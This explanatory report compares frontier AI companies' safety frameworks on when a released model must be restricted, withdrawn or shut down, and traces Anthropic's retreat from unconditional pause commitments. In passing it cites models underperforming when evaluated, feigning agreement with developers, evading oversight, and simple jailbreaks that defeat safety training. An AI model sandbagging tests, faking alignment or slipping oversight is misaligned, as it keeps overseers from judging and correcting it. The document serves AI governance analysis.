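# When AI companies' safety frameworks require a deployed system to be halted, withdrawn or shut down

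## What is the difference between a deployment gate and a condition for stopping a system already in use?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, known as safety frameworks, on how they assess and limit the models' severe risks. These risks include help with making biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems acting outside human control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published one by the time of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that researches AI safety.

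Much of a safety framework concerns the decision to release a model. A deployment gate is a condition that a company must meet before it releases a model or puts it to wider use. A halting condition is a written rule for when the company must stop or cut back training or use that is already under way. The two tend to be confused because "deploy" can mean either releasing a model or keeping it in service, so a company that promises not to deploy a dangerous model may have promised only to check before launch.

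### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said the framework's most notable feature was perhaps a commitment to pause scaling (building more capable models) or delay "the deployment of new models" whenever its capabilities got ahead of its safety procedures. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Its definition went further than Anthropic's summary, because it said a developer should state when it would be too dangerous "to continue deploying AI systems", as well as when it would be too dangerous to scale up. METR counted use by the developer's own staff as deployment. The idea of stopping a system already in use therefore dates from the start of these frameworks, although Anthropic's summary referred to new models.

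OpenAI followed with the first version of its own framework late in 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later. Most of this remains voluntary, though *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

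### The if-then form

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. In the general form given in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. The level of dangerous capability that triggers this requirement is called a capability threshold.

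In that paper's worked example, a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may keep the model's weights (its numerical parameters) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If the developer cannot meet these conditions, it should not deploy or even store the model until it can. Because tests of dangerous ability are imprecise, the developer can leave a buffer by acting when results suggest that the threshold is near.

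The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two thresholds that apply in sequence. If a model crosses the first, a capability threshold, the company then judges the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. The company may still release the model if that risk is acceptable. In 2025, for example, several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold and released them with heightened safeguards as a precaution, according to Bengio and colleagues.

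A rule of the form "If X, then Y must be in place" can apply after release as well as before it. The Carnegie example includes a ban on storing the model, so, taken literally, it would cover a model already in use. The difference between a gate and a stopping condition depends on when the company checks for X and what it has committed to do with a running model if Y is missing. If it checks only before launch, the rule is a gate.

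### One model from training to retirement

Suppose a company builds a model called Kestrel. It could go through the stages listed in the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a survey of safety practices: training, small-scale use inside the company, large-scale release, the addition of tools or internet access, and irreversible release.

During training, the company tests Kestrel at intervals. If a result is worrying, the company can pause training, which means stopping temporarily and intending to resume. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with its most advanced models. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This is a rather loose restart condition, a statement of what a company must show before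 it resumes a halted activity.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff and systems use Kestrel before the public has it. The UK survey treats this stage as having its own dangers, since someone may steal the model or it may do harm inside the company. A gate that applies only to public release does not restrict internal use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, found it unclear whether Amazon's promise not to deploy covers internal use. The company can also pause internal use after it has begun.

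Kestrel then reaches the gate before public release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a real model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at this stage because, in the words of its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. This was a deployment gate because the public did not have the model, so OpenAI had no customers to cut off.

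Once Kestrel has customers, the company can act in several ways. The mildest is restriction, which keeps the model in service with fewer users, functions, tools or permissions. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of emergency responses for released models, lists several forms: blocking particular users, capping outputs per hour, filtering outputs, shortening the text the model can take in, and forbidding high-stakes uses. A rollback replaces Kestrel with an earlier or less capable version. Withdrawal, which some frameworks call de-deployment, ends existing users' access. Shutdown stops every running copy, including those inside the company. *Deployment corrections* uses "model shutdown" for both removal from the market and destruction of the model, but the two are worth distinguishing because a company can withdraw a model from its customers and keep using it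 itself. The trigger for any of these steps is the finding or event that puts a halting condition into effect.

All of this assumes that Kestrel runs on machines the company controls and that customers use it over a network. If the company had instead published Kestrel as open weights, anyone could download the model and run it without the company. The company could stop offering the file, but it could not recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their scheme because they think the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. For an open-weight model, the gate before publication is nearly the last point at which the developer can stop the model from being used.

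Eventually a newer model does Kestrel's work better or more cheaply, and the company retires Kestrel. Customers lose access, as they would in a safety halt, but no finding about risk prompted the decision. The company also chose a date that suited its business, so the retirement is poor evidence that it could stop a model within hours when doing so would cost it money. The newer model will probably be more capable, so if Kestrel had a dangerous ability, its successor may well have it too.

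### Why danger can appear after release

If tests before release were complete, and nothing changed afterwards, a good gate would be enough. Neither holds.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get models to comply anyway. Some are very simple. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get past safety training, and other work in which using a language uncommon in the training data had a similar effect. A company may have judged residual risk correctly on the evidence it had before deployment, but that judgement can still become wrong when someone publishes a new jailbreak, even though the model has not changed.

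A released model can also become more capable. METR's definition of scaling included better tools and plugins, better prompting and further training on new data, as well as building larger models. O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company raises the hourly limit on customer requests. Developers had been trying to use the model to build autonomous agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps. Their agents now work because they no longer stall a few minutes into each hour, and many products follow. Journalists then discover that such agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the hourly limit for everyone except approved customers in safety-critical work, and lifts it some months later, after identifying the culprits and adding further controls. A deployment gate that assessed only the original model under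 the original limit would have given the company no reason to block its release.

Tests can also miss dangerous abilities. An evaluator who sees none may not have found the prompt, extra training or tool that would bring one out. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have underperformed when being evaluated. Ordinary benchmarks miss problems too. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. The study concerned everyday errors, not catastrophic ones, but there is no obvious reason why the gap between scores and behaviour should close when the stakes rise.

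Long tasks widen that gap. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, independent of the other steps. A 100-step test would catch such an action about 1% of the time, while a 10,000-step task would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. The real problem seems to be worse, because long tasks can also produce new kinds of failure. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks had revealed new failures that its existing pre-deployment tests did not capture. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and gave users more control, and then restored limited access.

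OpenAI concluded that releasing models in stages is valuable because developers learn things from use that they cannot learn from tests. This has merit, and the UK survey likewise advises small-scale, reversible deployment before anything large or irreversible. But the argument depends on the developer being willing and able to reverse a deployment. A company that expects to discover some dangers only through use needs to decide beforehand how it will respond. It also needs a way to notice them, which takes information that its own pre-release tests do not supply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the information used for monitoring after release: data on where companies have integrated a model and how much people use it, data from individual applications, and reports of incidents and their effects.

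### What the Seoul signatories promised

The Seoul commitments are the closest to a shared standard for the frameworks, so it matters whether they apply to models already in use. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, commits each company to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Under paragraph IV, signatories will set out explicit processes for when a model meets or exceeds those thresholds, including processes to "further develop and deploy" only if they assess that residual risk would stay below them. In the extreme, if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

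On a narrow reading, this is a deployment gate. "Would stay below" refers to a decision not yet made, and "not deploy at all" most naturally describes a model that has never been released. The text does not mention withdrawing, restricting or recalling a model.

The broader reading also has support. Signatories agreed to assess risks across the whole lifecycle and, under paragraph V, to work on monitoring whether safeguards remain adequate and on adding more where needed. It would also be odd to accept a risk defined as intolerable because the model was already on sale. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, seems to have understood the promise this way. In the UK government's official announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), he welcomed the companies' commitment "to halt their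 models where they present extreme risks" until they could make them safe.

The narrow reading fits the wording of the commitments better, although the broad reading fits their purpose. A company could serve that purpose by including a withdrawal rule in the "explicit processes" that paragraph IV calls for, but the paragraph does not require one. Seven months earlier, the UK government, which later co-hosted the Seoul summit, had used clearer language in its survey of practices, which included preparations to "reduce access to deployed models" and to carry out rapid rollback or withdrawal. The survey also suggested that companies decide in advance which kinds of misuse would warrant such a step, who would have to approve it and how quickly it would happen. The commitments include none of this, so a signatory could publish a framework with no rule for withdrawing a released model and still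 comply with the letter of the commitments.

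## Which companies' frameworks say when a deployed system must be stopped?

Many of the published frameworks, including most of the newest ones, do not specify what a company would do about a dangerous model that already had customers. The Seoul commitments do not specify this either.

At least five companies have issued new texts in 2026. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced an earlier framework on 7 April, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, explains to regulators how the company meets Californian and European rules and is separate from its Preparedness Framework. Of the Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI texts, only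 xAI's includes a provision for shutting down a running system, under which xAI "may" do so.

### What METR counted

METR's comparison, last updated in December 2025, covers more companies. It checks twelve frameworks for nine elements, two of which concern stopping. METR found conditions for "halting deployment plans" in nine frameworks and conditions for "halting development plans" in eight. Six companies have both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver have only the deployment conditions. The chipmaker NVIDIA and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, have only the development conditions. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, has neither.

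Removing a model from service is not one of the nine elements. METR describes the purpose of the deployment element as "refusing to deploy systems without the appropriate safeguards", which is a decision about launch. Under that element, METR also quotes a stronger commitment from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, which promised to "de-deploy the model" and substitute a less capable one if interim measures could not contain the risk. METR credits Amazon with the same element but quotes it only on refusing release. The figure of nine is therefore not a count of companies that have promised to withdraw a model.

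METR also applies a loose standard for what counts as a condition. It lists Google DeepMind under both the development and deployment headings because of a single passage, which describes acceptable risk but doesn't mention a halt. It lists NVIDIA under development because the company mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", without saying when that would be. As OpenAI's deployment condition, METR quotes rules under which an advisory group can find the safeguards insufficient, and the chief executive or a designee then decides. These rules only set out how to make the decision, so a company could follow them and still release every model.

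METR may have been too strict with Magic, which it leaves out of the deployment column despite quoting the company as requiring safeguards before wide release if its tests reveal certain dangers. These are not serious faults in a comparison meant to show which topics the frameworks cover, but the counts of nine and eight probably overstate how many companies have committed themselves to stopping something in circumstances an outsider could recognise.

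METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed in late 2025 that six signatories of the Seoul commitments had not yet published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

### Refusing release, pausing development and removing a model

Suppose that Kestrel, the imaginary model described earlier, has been on sale for six months when its maker learns of a jailbreak that gets it to give real help with a biological weapon, and nobody has a fix yet. If the company's framework only forbids releasing unsafe models, the company must hold back Kestrel's next version, but customers can go on using the current one. They can also go on using it if the framework only requires a pause in development, which would stop the training of Kestrel's successor. The company would have to withdraw Kestrel only if the framework had a clause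 on removing models from service.

METR gives two reasons to pause development, both of which apply whether or not the model has users. A model with dangerous abilities is worth stealing, so it is hazardous to keep training one without the security to protect its weights. Some problems, such as a model feigning agreement with its developers' aims, may also be detectable only during training. However, pausing training does not stop harm that a released model is already helping someone to cause.

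The table sorts the clauses by what they can stop. For the seven companies from Microsoft down, it uses the wording that METR quoted in December 2025, which the companies may have revised since. METR chose those quotations to illustrate its nine elements, so any of the seven may also have a removal clause that METR did not quote.

| Company and text | What the clause can stop | Condition | Verb | Models already in public use |
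|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | External release and high-risk internal use; training, by implication, on security grounds | Residual risk not judged acceptable | Release happens "only after" approval | No removal clause |
| Meta, April 2026 | Training and deployment, which Meta defines to include internal use | High or critical risk without validated safeguards | "will only continue" | No removal clause |
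| xAI, June 2026 | Training, release and use | Risk not judged acceptable | "will only proceed" | Unclear |
| xAI, June 2026, incident clause | A running system | Continued running would unjustifiably raise risk | "may" | Temporary shutdown, at xAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Release and, by implication, development and internal use | Residual risk above acceptable levels | "is not deployed" | No removal clause |
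| Microsoft | Development and deployment | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | "will" | Unclear |
| G42 | Deployment (by restriction) and development | Required level of safeguards or security out of reach | "must" | Restriction, on one reading |
| Amazon | Release | Critical threshold met and safeguards inadequate | "will not" | None quoted |
| Naver | Release | Safeguards not proven effective | "should" | Monitoring only |
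| Magic | Development and wide release | Tests not ready, or a danger found | "will" | None quoted |
| NVIDIA | Development | "when necessary" | None | None quoted |
| Cohere | Nothing quoted | None | None | None quoted |

### Promises about the next release

Amazon's clause is a clear example of a refusal to release. Amazon tests a model, adds safeguards if the model has reached a critical threshold, and tests again. If the safeguards still do not deal with the risk, Amazon "will not deploy the model" until it has better ones. Amazon also says it will re-evaluate deployed models before any major update that could make them more capable, so it could discover a dangerous ability in a model that customers are already using. The promise not to deploy is most naturally read as blocking the update. That would be enough if the update introduced the danger, but if the older version had the same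 ability, customers would still have access to it.

Naver's commitment is less firm. It says that it "should only deploy" systems whose safeguards have proven effective and should monitor them continuously afterwards. The passages METR quotes do not specify what Naver would do if the monitoring found a problem.

Magic promises to halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. This trigger is unusual, since most frameworks require a company to act when tests reveal a danger. It is easier to check than most conditions, because an outsider would need to know only the score and whether the tests existed. It also prevents a company from avoiding a halt by never running the tests. But the clause covers only development, so someone already using one of Magic's models would not notice if it took effect.

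Meta's case is harder to judge because its wording has changed. Its first framework, from February 2025, listed "Stop development" as the measure for a model at the critical risk threshold and "Do not release" for one at the high threshold. Version 2 changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Meta announced the change in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling the new version "more rigorous".

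The labels softened more than the rules did. The old framework already allowed staff to bring a high-risk model down to moderate risk by adding safeguards, and it required development to stop only where the risk "cannot be mitigated". Under the new one, development of a critical-risk model must still stop until Meta has completed its assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also widened the main test from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to whether it could "substantially contribute to" one, which more models will meet.

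The change still raises some concern because the old labels made stopping the default at the highest threshold, while the new ones make continuing with safeguards the default. This could matter when staff disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. Meta's summary of its thresholds also uses a looser standard than its main text, allowing development of a critical-risk model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta did publish a change log, so outsiders can see and debate the revision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies' commitments seemed to have weakened without clear justification, and that without such logs it is hard to tell weakening from sensible adaptation.

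Version 2 of Meta's framework contains no rule for withdrawing a model that people are using. Meta will monitor whether its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse keep working, and it has an incident response programme. If a model is involved in a major incident, Meta will promptly update the report it published on that model's risks, but it does not say that it would withdraw the model. Meta defines loss of control partly as losing the ability to shut AI systems down, and it intends its models to accept being shut down, but it does not say when it would shut one down. The framework also allows Meta to publish a model's weights, after which Meta could not shut that model down.

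### Does "deployment" include people already using the model?

If Microsoft identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices have caught up. This could be among the strongest promises that METR quotes, depending again on what "deployment" means. If it means release, Microsoft could pause it by taking on no new customers and adding the model to no new products, while existing users carried on as before. If it also means keeping a model in service, a pause would cut those users off.

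The broader reading has some support. The promise covers risks that Microsoft identifies "during the implementation of this framework", which includes watching for abuse after release. Microsoft could therefore discover a risk it could not mitigate after the model already had many users, and a pause that left them all with access would be an odd response. But when Microsoft discusses monitoring directly, it says it will apply "mitigations and remediation as appropriate" and adjust its customer documentation, which suggests that the service would stay open while Microsoft fixed it.

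A business that has built a product on a Microsoft model cannot tell from this sentence whether the product would stop working. Microsoft could settle this by adding a few words about existing customers. The pause would last until mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk", but Microsoft does not say who would judge that they had, or on what evidence.

Under G42's framework, a model's deployment "must be restricted" if the company cannot achieve the level of safeguards required for that model, on a scale of one to four. At level two, even a determined person should be unable to get reliable advice on weapons of mass destruction. At level four, the safeguards should withstand concerted, state-backed attempts to bypass them. If G42 cannot achieve the necessary level of security, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities.

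Restriction makes sense for a model already in service, perhaps more than for one awaiting launch. If a model needs level-three safeguards and a new jailbreak shows that its safeguards reach only level two, G42 would have to restrict an existing deployment. Among the passages METR quotes from these seven companies, this comes closest to a rule about current users. The rule is still fairly weak, because lowering usage limits or removing one feature would count as restriction, and G42 sets no deadline for deciding that a safeguard level can't be reached. The levels also apply only to products deployed externally, so the rule does not cover G42's own use of its models.

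### Acceptable risk at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, its name for capability thresholds. When a model reaches one of these levels for misuse, Google DeepMind will deem the remaining risk acceptable "for further development or deployment" if safeguards have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level and the security around the model's weights is adequate. The framework does not say what happens if either condition is unmet.

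External deployments "take place only after" the responsible governance body has found the residual risk acceptable, so a finding of unacceptable risk blocks a new model's launch. Because this rule covers only the launch, it does not imply that a model already on the market must be stopped after such a finding.

For misuse, the safeguards test applies only to external deployment. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating that research or building the company's security systems. The test doesn't apply to further development in either case, so poor safeguards would not interrupt training, though poor security might. METR had listed Google DeepMind among the eight companies with a condition for halting development, but the current text at most implies one, and only for security. Google DeepMind may also judge its security adequate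 because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

Google DeepMind may revise a model's risk assessment and safety case after release, based on monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument that a model's severe risks are at an acceptable level. A governance body reviews material changes to the safety case, and its review "might result in updates to the related residual risk assessment or safety case". The company may therefore revise a failing safety case, but the framework does not say what happens to the model if nobody can write a convincing one.

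Google DeepMind's framework states a response to a bad finding in two cases. If internal use of models that may be able to evade basic oversight would pose an unacceptable risk without more safeguards, Google DeepMind will apply them. If a model has reached a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company "aims to share" relevant information with the appropriate government authorities. One would most expect a company to withdraw a model in this second case, but the framework's stated response is to inform the government. Google DeepMind would presumably do more, and it notes that its other risk management processes may lead to stricter measures than the framework specifies. But those processes are not part of the published commitment, so nobody outside can hold the company to them.

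### Clauses written for emergencies

xAI has two provisions that might apply to a model in use. The first is in its rules on accepting risk: xAI "will only proceed with" the development, sale or use of a model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This closely follows the wording of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes.

This provision may also apply after launch, because it covers "use". xAI carries out a full risk assessment of its models at least once a year, and it may run smaller evaluations after a serious incident or when it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting a risk have changed. If xAI found through one of these that a deployed model's risks were unacceptable, it could not "proceed" with the model's use, which is a reasonable argument that xAI has a firm halting condition. But xAI describes these evaluations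 as a precondition for public release. The measures it then lists are limiting some functions to trusted parties, adding controls for particular kinds of user, and assessing the risk again. It does not mention withdrawing the model from people who already have it.

The second provision, in the part on incidents, is much more explicit. If xAI determines that letting a system keep running would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a risk", it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until it has a more targeted response. This clearly covers existing users. But the provision only permits a shutdown, which xAI could have carried out anyway. The restart condition is also weak, because xAI has to develop the targeted response but doesn't have to show that it works.

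An earlier version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), had almost the same clause, but the danger had to be a "catastrophic event". The trigger is now wider. It is also vaguer, because a risk is already a chance of harm, and it is hard to say what increasing the likelihood of a risk means. xAI did strengthen the surrounding text, although shutdown is optional in both versions. In 2025 it said that it "may take steps such as the following" in response to an imminent threat. It now says that it will investigate critical incidents and, if necessary, act to contain them.

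A halting condition is useful only if the company commits to act and makes clear what it would stop. Microsoft says it "will" act but leaves unclear what it would stop, while xAI is clear about what it would stop but says only that it "may" act.

Companies have some reason to leave emergency decisions open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and accepts that this may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty. A full shutdown also affects every user, including the innocent. If a few accounts are responsible for an attack, it is usually better to block them, which is the first step xAI lists. But a company could keep this flexibility and still commit, for example, to shutting a system down if narrower measures have not contained the threat within a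 stated number of hours. The current wording gives outsiders little to check. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses companies' safety practices, concluded that the updated frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack clear decision authority.

xAI's 2025 framework put its shutdown clause in the section on governance, and the separate section on deployment decisions did not mention it. Someone who looked for a halting condition only under "deployment" would have missed it. For this reason, and because METR has no element for incident response, a blank in the table is not proof that a company has no such clause.

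OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes no circumstances in which a model would be taken out of service. Its section on safety incidents explains that OpenAI may learn of one from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff use an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan to judge the incident's severity and decide whom to notify. Response teams then investigate and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". Afterwards OpenAI works on the root causes and considers whether it must report the incident to the authorities. The section does not mention restriction, rollback, withdrawal or shutdown, though containing an incident could involve any of these and the internal plan may well be more specific.

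OpenAI's rule on release has the same ambiguity as Microsoft's. If the residual risk is too high, "the model is not deployed unless" OpenAI adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce it. OpenAI also says that it may assess risks after deployment, and that monitoring after launch helps it see whether a model needs more safeguards. It does not say that it must withdraw a model that fails a later assessment, though a generous reader could infer that duty from these statements together.

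OpenAI comes close to listing triggers for halting a model. Whenever it accepts a model's risks, it records its justification, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Except for models covered by the EU's AI Act, it doesn't say what it will do if one of those conditions occurs. For those models, if something such as a serious incident materially undermines its grounds for accepting the risk, OpenAI will carry out a new assessment and update its report on the model as appropriate, but it does not commit to suspending or restricting the model during the assessment.

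## Why did Anthropic give up its unconditional commitment to pause?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required it to withdraw a released model that it could not make safe enough, a duty that the other companies' frameworks omit or leave unclear. The policy also required it to pause training in some circumstances. Anthropic dropped these rules when it rewrote the policy, mainly because it had come to think that a company that stops alone may leave the world less safe. This is a serious argument against promising long pauses in development, but a much weaker one against promising to withdraw a single model.

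### What the old policy required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level had a deployment standard, meant to prevent misuse, and a security standard, meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. A model needed both ASL-3 standards if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below this threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic would also reassess existing models when needed, so it could find that a model that already had users required the ASL-3 standards.

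Suppose that Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier, came under this policy, and that six months after launch its maker found that it needed ASL-3 safeguards which were not ready. The company would have had to take these steps:

1. Look for interim measures that give the same level of assurance as ASL-3 but are quicker or simpler to introduce. The company might block some responses, hand biology questions to a less capable model, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. If several measures would be safe enough, it picks the one that changes least for customers.
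2. If no interim measure reduces the risk adequately, "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the capability threshold.
3. Bring Kestrel back, if it wishes, once it can meet the ASL-3 deployment standard.

None of the current clauses in the table above is as complete. The restart condition in the third step required Anthropic to meet the deployment standard by showing through adversarial testing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. Anthropic also had to show that it would find and fix new jailbreaks promptly.

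The clause had gaps. Anthropic judged for itself whether an interim measure was good enough, set no deadline beyond acting "promptly", and expected to need the second step only rarely. The clause also mentioned only ASL-3. Anthropic had promised to describe the next level before it trained or deployed a model that needed it, but until it did, there was no higher standard that a more dangerous model could fail to meet.

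Withdrawing a model does not prevent theft of its weights, so version 2.2 had a parallel rule for security. If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 security standard for a model's weights, it would first try something simpler, such as keeping them on an isolated network, and if that was not enough, it would delete them. Deletion goes further than a shutdown because the company would have to train the model again instead of restarting it.

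Another rule covered pretraining, the main early stage of training. Anthropic would track a new model's capabilities during this stage. If they matched or exceeded those of a model that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. Weak safeguards against misuse would not have stopped training. That is reasonable, because a model still in training has no customers who could misuse it, but it made the rule narrower than the policy's opening summary, which described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate measures.

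Anthropic also undertook to rehearse for emergencies, including ones in which it would have to restrict access to a deployed model.

### What version 3 requires instead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it already had for models that could help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding and include security that could withstand much better-resourced attackers. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

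The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significant further risks. In each report, Anthropic must assess the residual risk and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic therefore has to reconsider regularly whether to keep deployed models in service, which is an improvement on checking only before launch. But the policy does not specify what happens if Anthropic concludes that the risk is not justified.

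The second document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic does seem to act on the goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records, for example, that the company built an automated system for finding weaknesses in its filters against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two, whereas the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic can also change the goals easily. In May, it moved the deadline for a security project from 15 May to 30 September because it preferred to use the resources for other security work. None of the published goals concerns the ability to withdraw a model or stop its running copies.

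What remains of the old duty to stop is in Appendix A of the policy, which sets out three scenarios that depend on competitors.

| Scenario | What Anthropic will do | Must it delay development and deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
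| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it has done so |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

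Both duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is probably a major cause. The roadmap gives early 2027 as the earliest plausible date for AI systems of roughly this kind, so neither duty seems to have applied yet.

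The scenarios also leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and one close competitor both have highly capable models, and the competitor's safeguards are poor. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. This could easily be the normal situation in a race between several companies.

Version 3.0 did not mention pausing in any other case. After readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer, Anthropic issued version 3.1 on 2 April 2026. Under that version, the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even outside the three scenarios. Anthropic's page of updates to the policy (2026) presents this as a clarification, since the company had always been free to pause. But every company is free to pause, and the new wording still allows Anthropic to decide against it.

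Three more revisions followed, the last of which, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. They changed some threshold definitions, the arrangements for outside review and the rules on who may read an unredacted Risk Report. Version 3.4 still contains no explicit duty to withdraw a deployed model. It also lacks the earlier rules on deleting weights and pausing training, and the earlier promise to rehearse for emergencies.

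The nearest substitute for the commitment to pause is the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections. If a new jailbreak defeated those protections, Anthropic would be failing to keep that promise, but the policy specifies no consequence. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund likewise find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet its remaining unilateral commitments. It might, since it suspended a released model, Fable 5, in June 2026, although no clause in its policy required it to.

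### The collective-action argument

Some of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite were practical. When it announced version 3.0 (2026), the company reported that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long trial that it supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with automated research. Two weeks before the rewrite, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

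Anthropic also found that governments had acted slowly, and that it might not be able to meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

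These problems explain why Anthropic expected to have trouble keeping its old promises. Its argument that it should not have made them in that form is about collective action, and runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. What matters to society is the total risk, rather than the part that comes from Anthropic's models.
3. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
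4. This loss could outweigh the risk that the pause removed.
5. Such a situation has not yet arisen, but it is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic concludes that it should not commit itself to pausing regardless of what others do.

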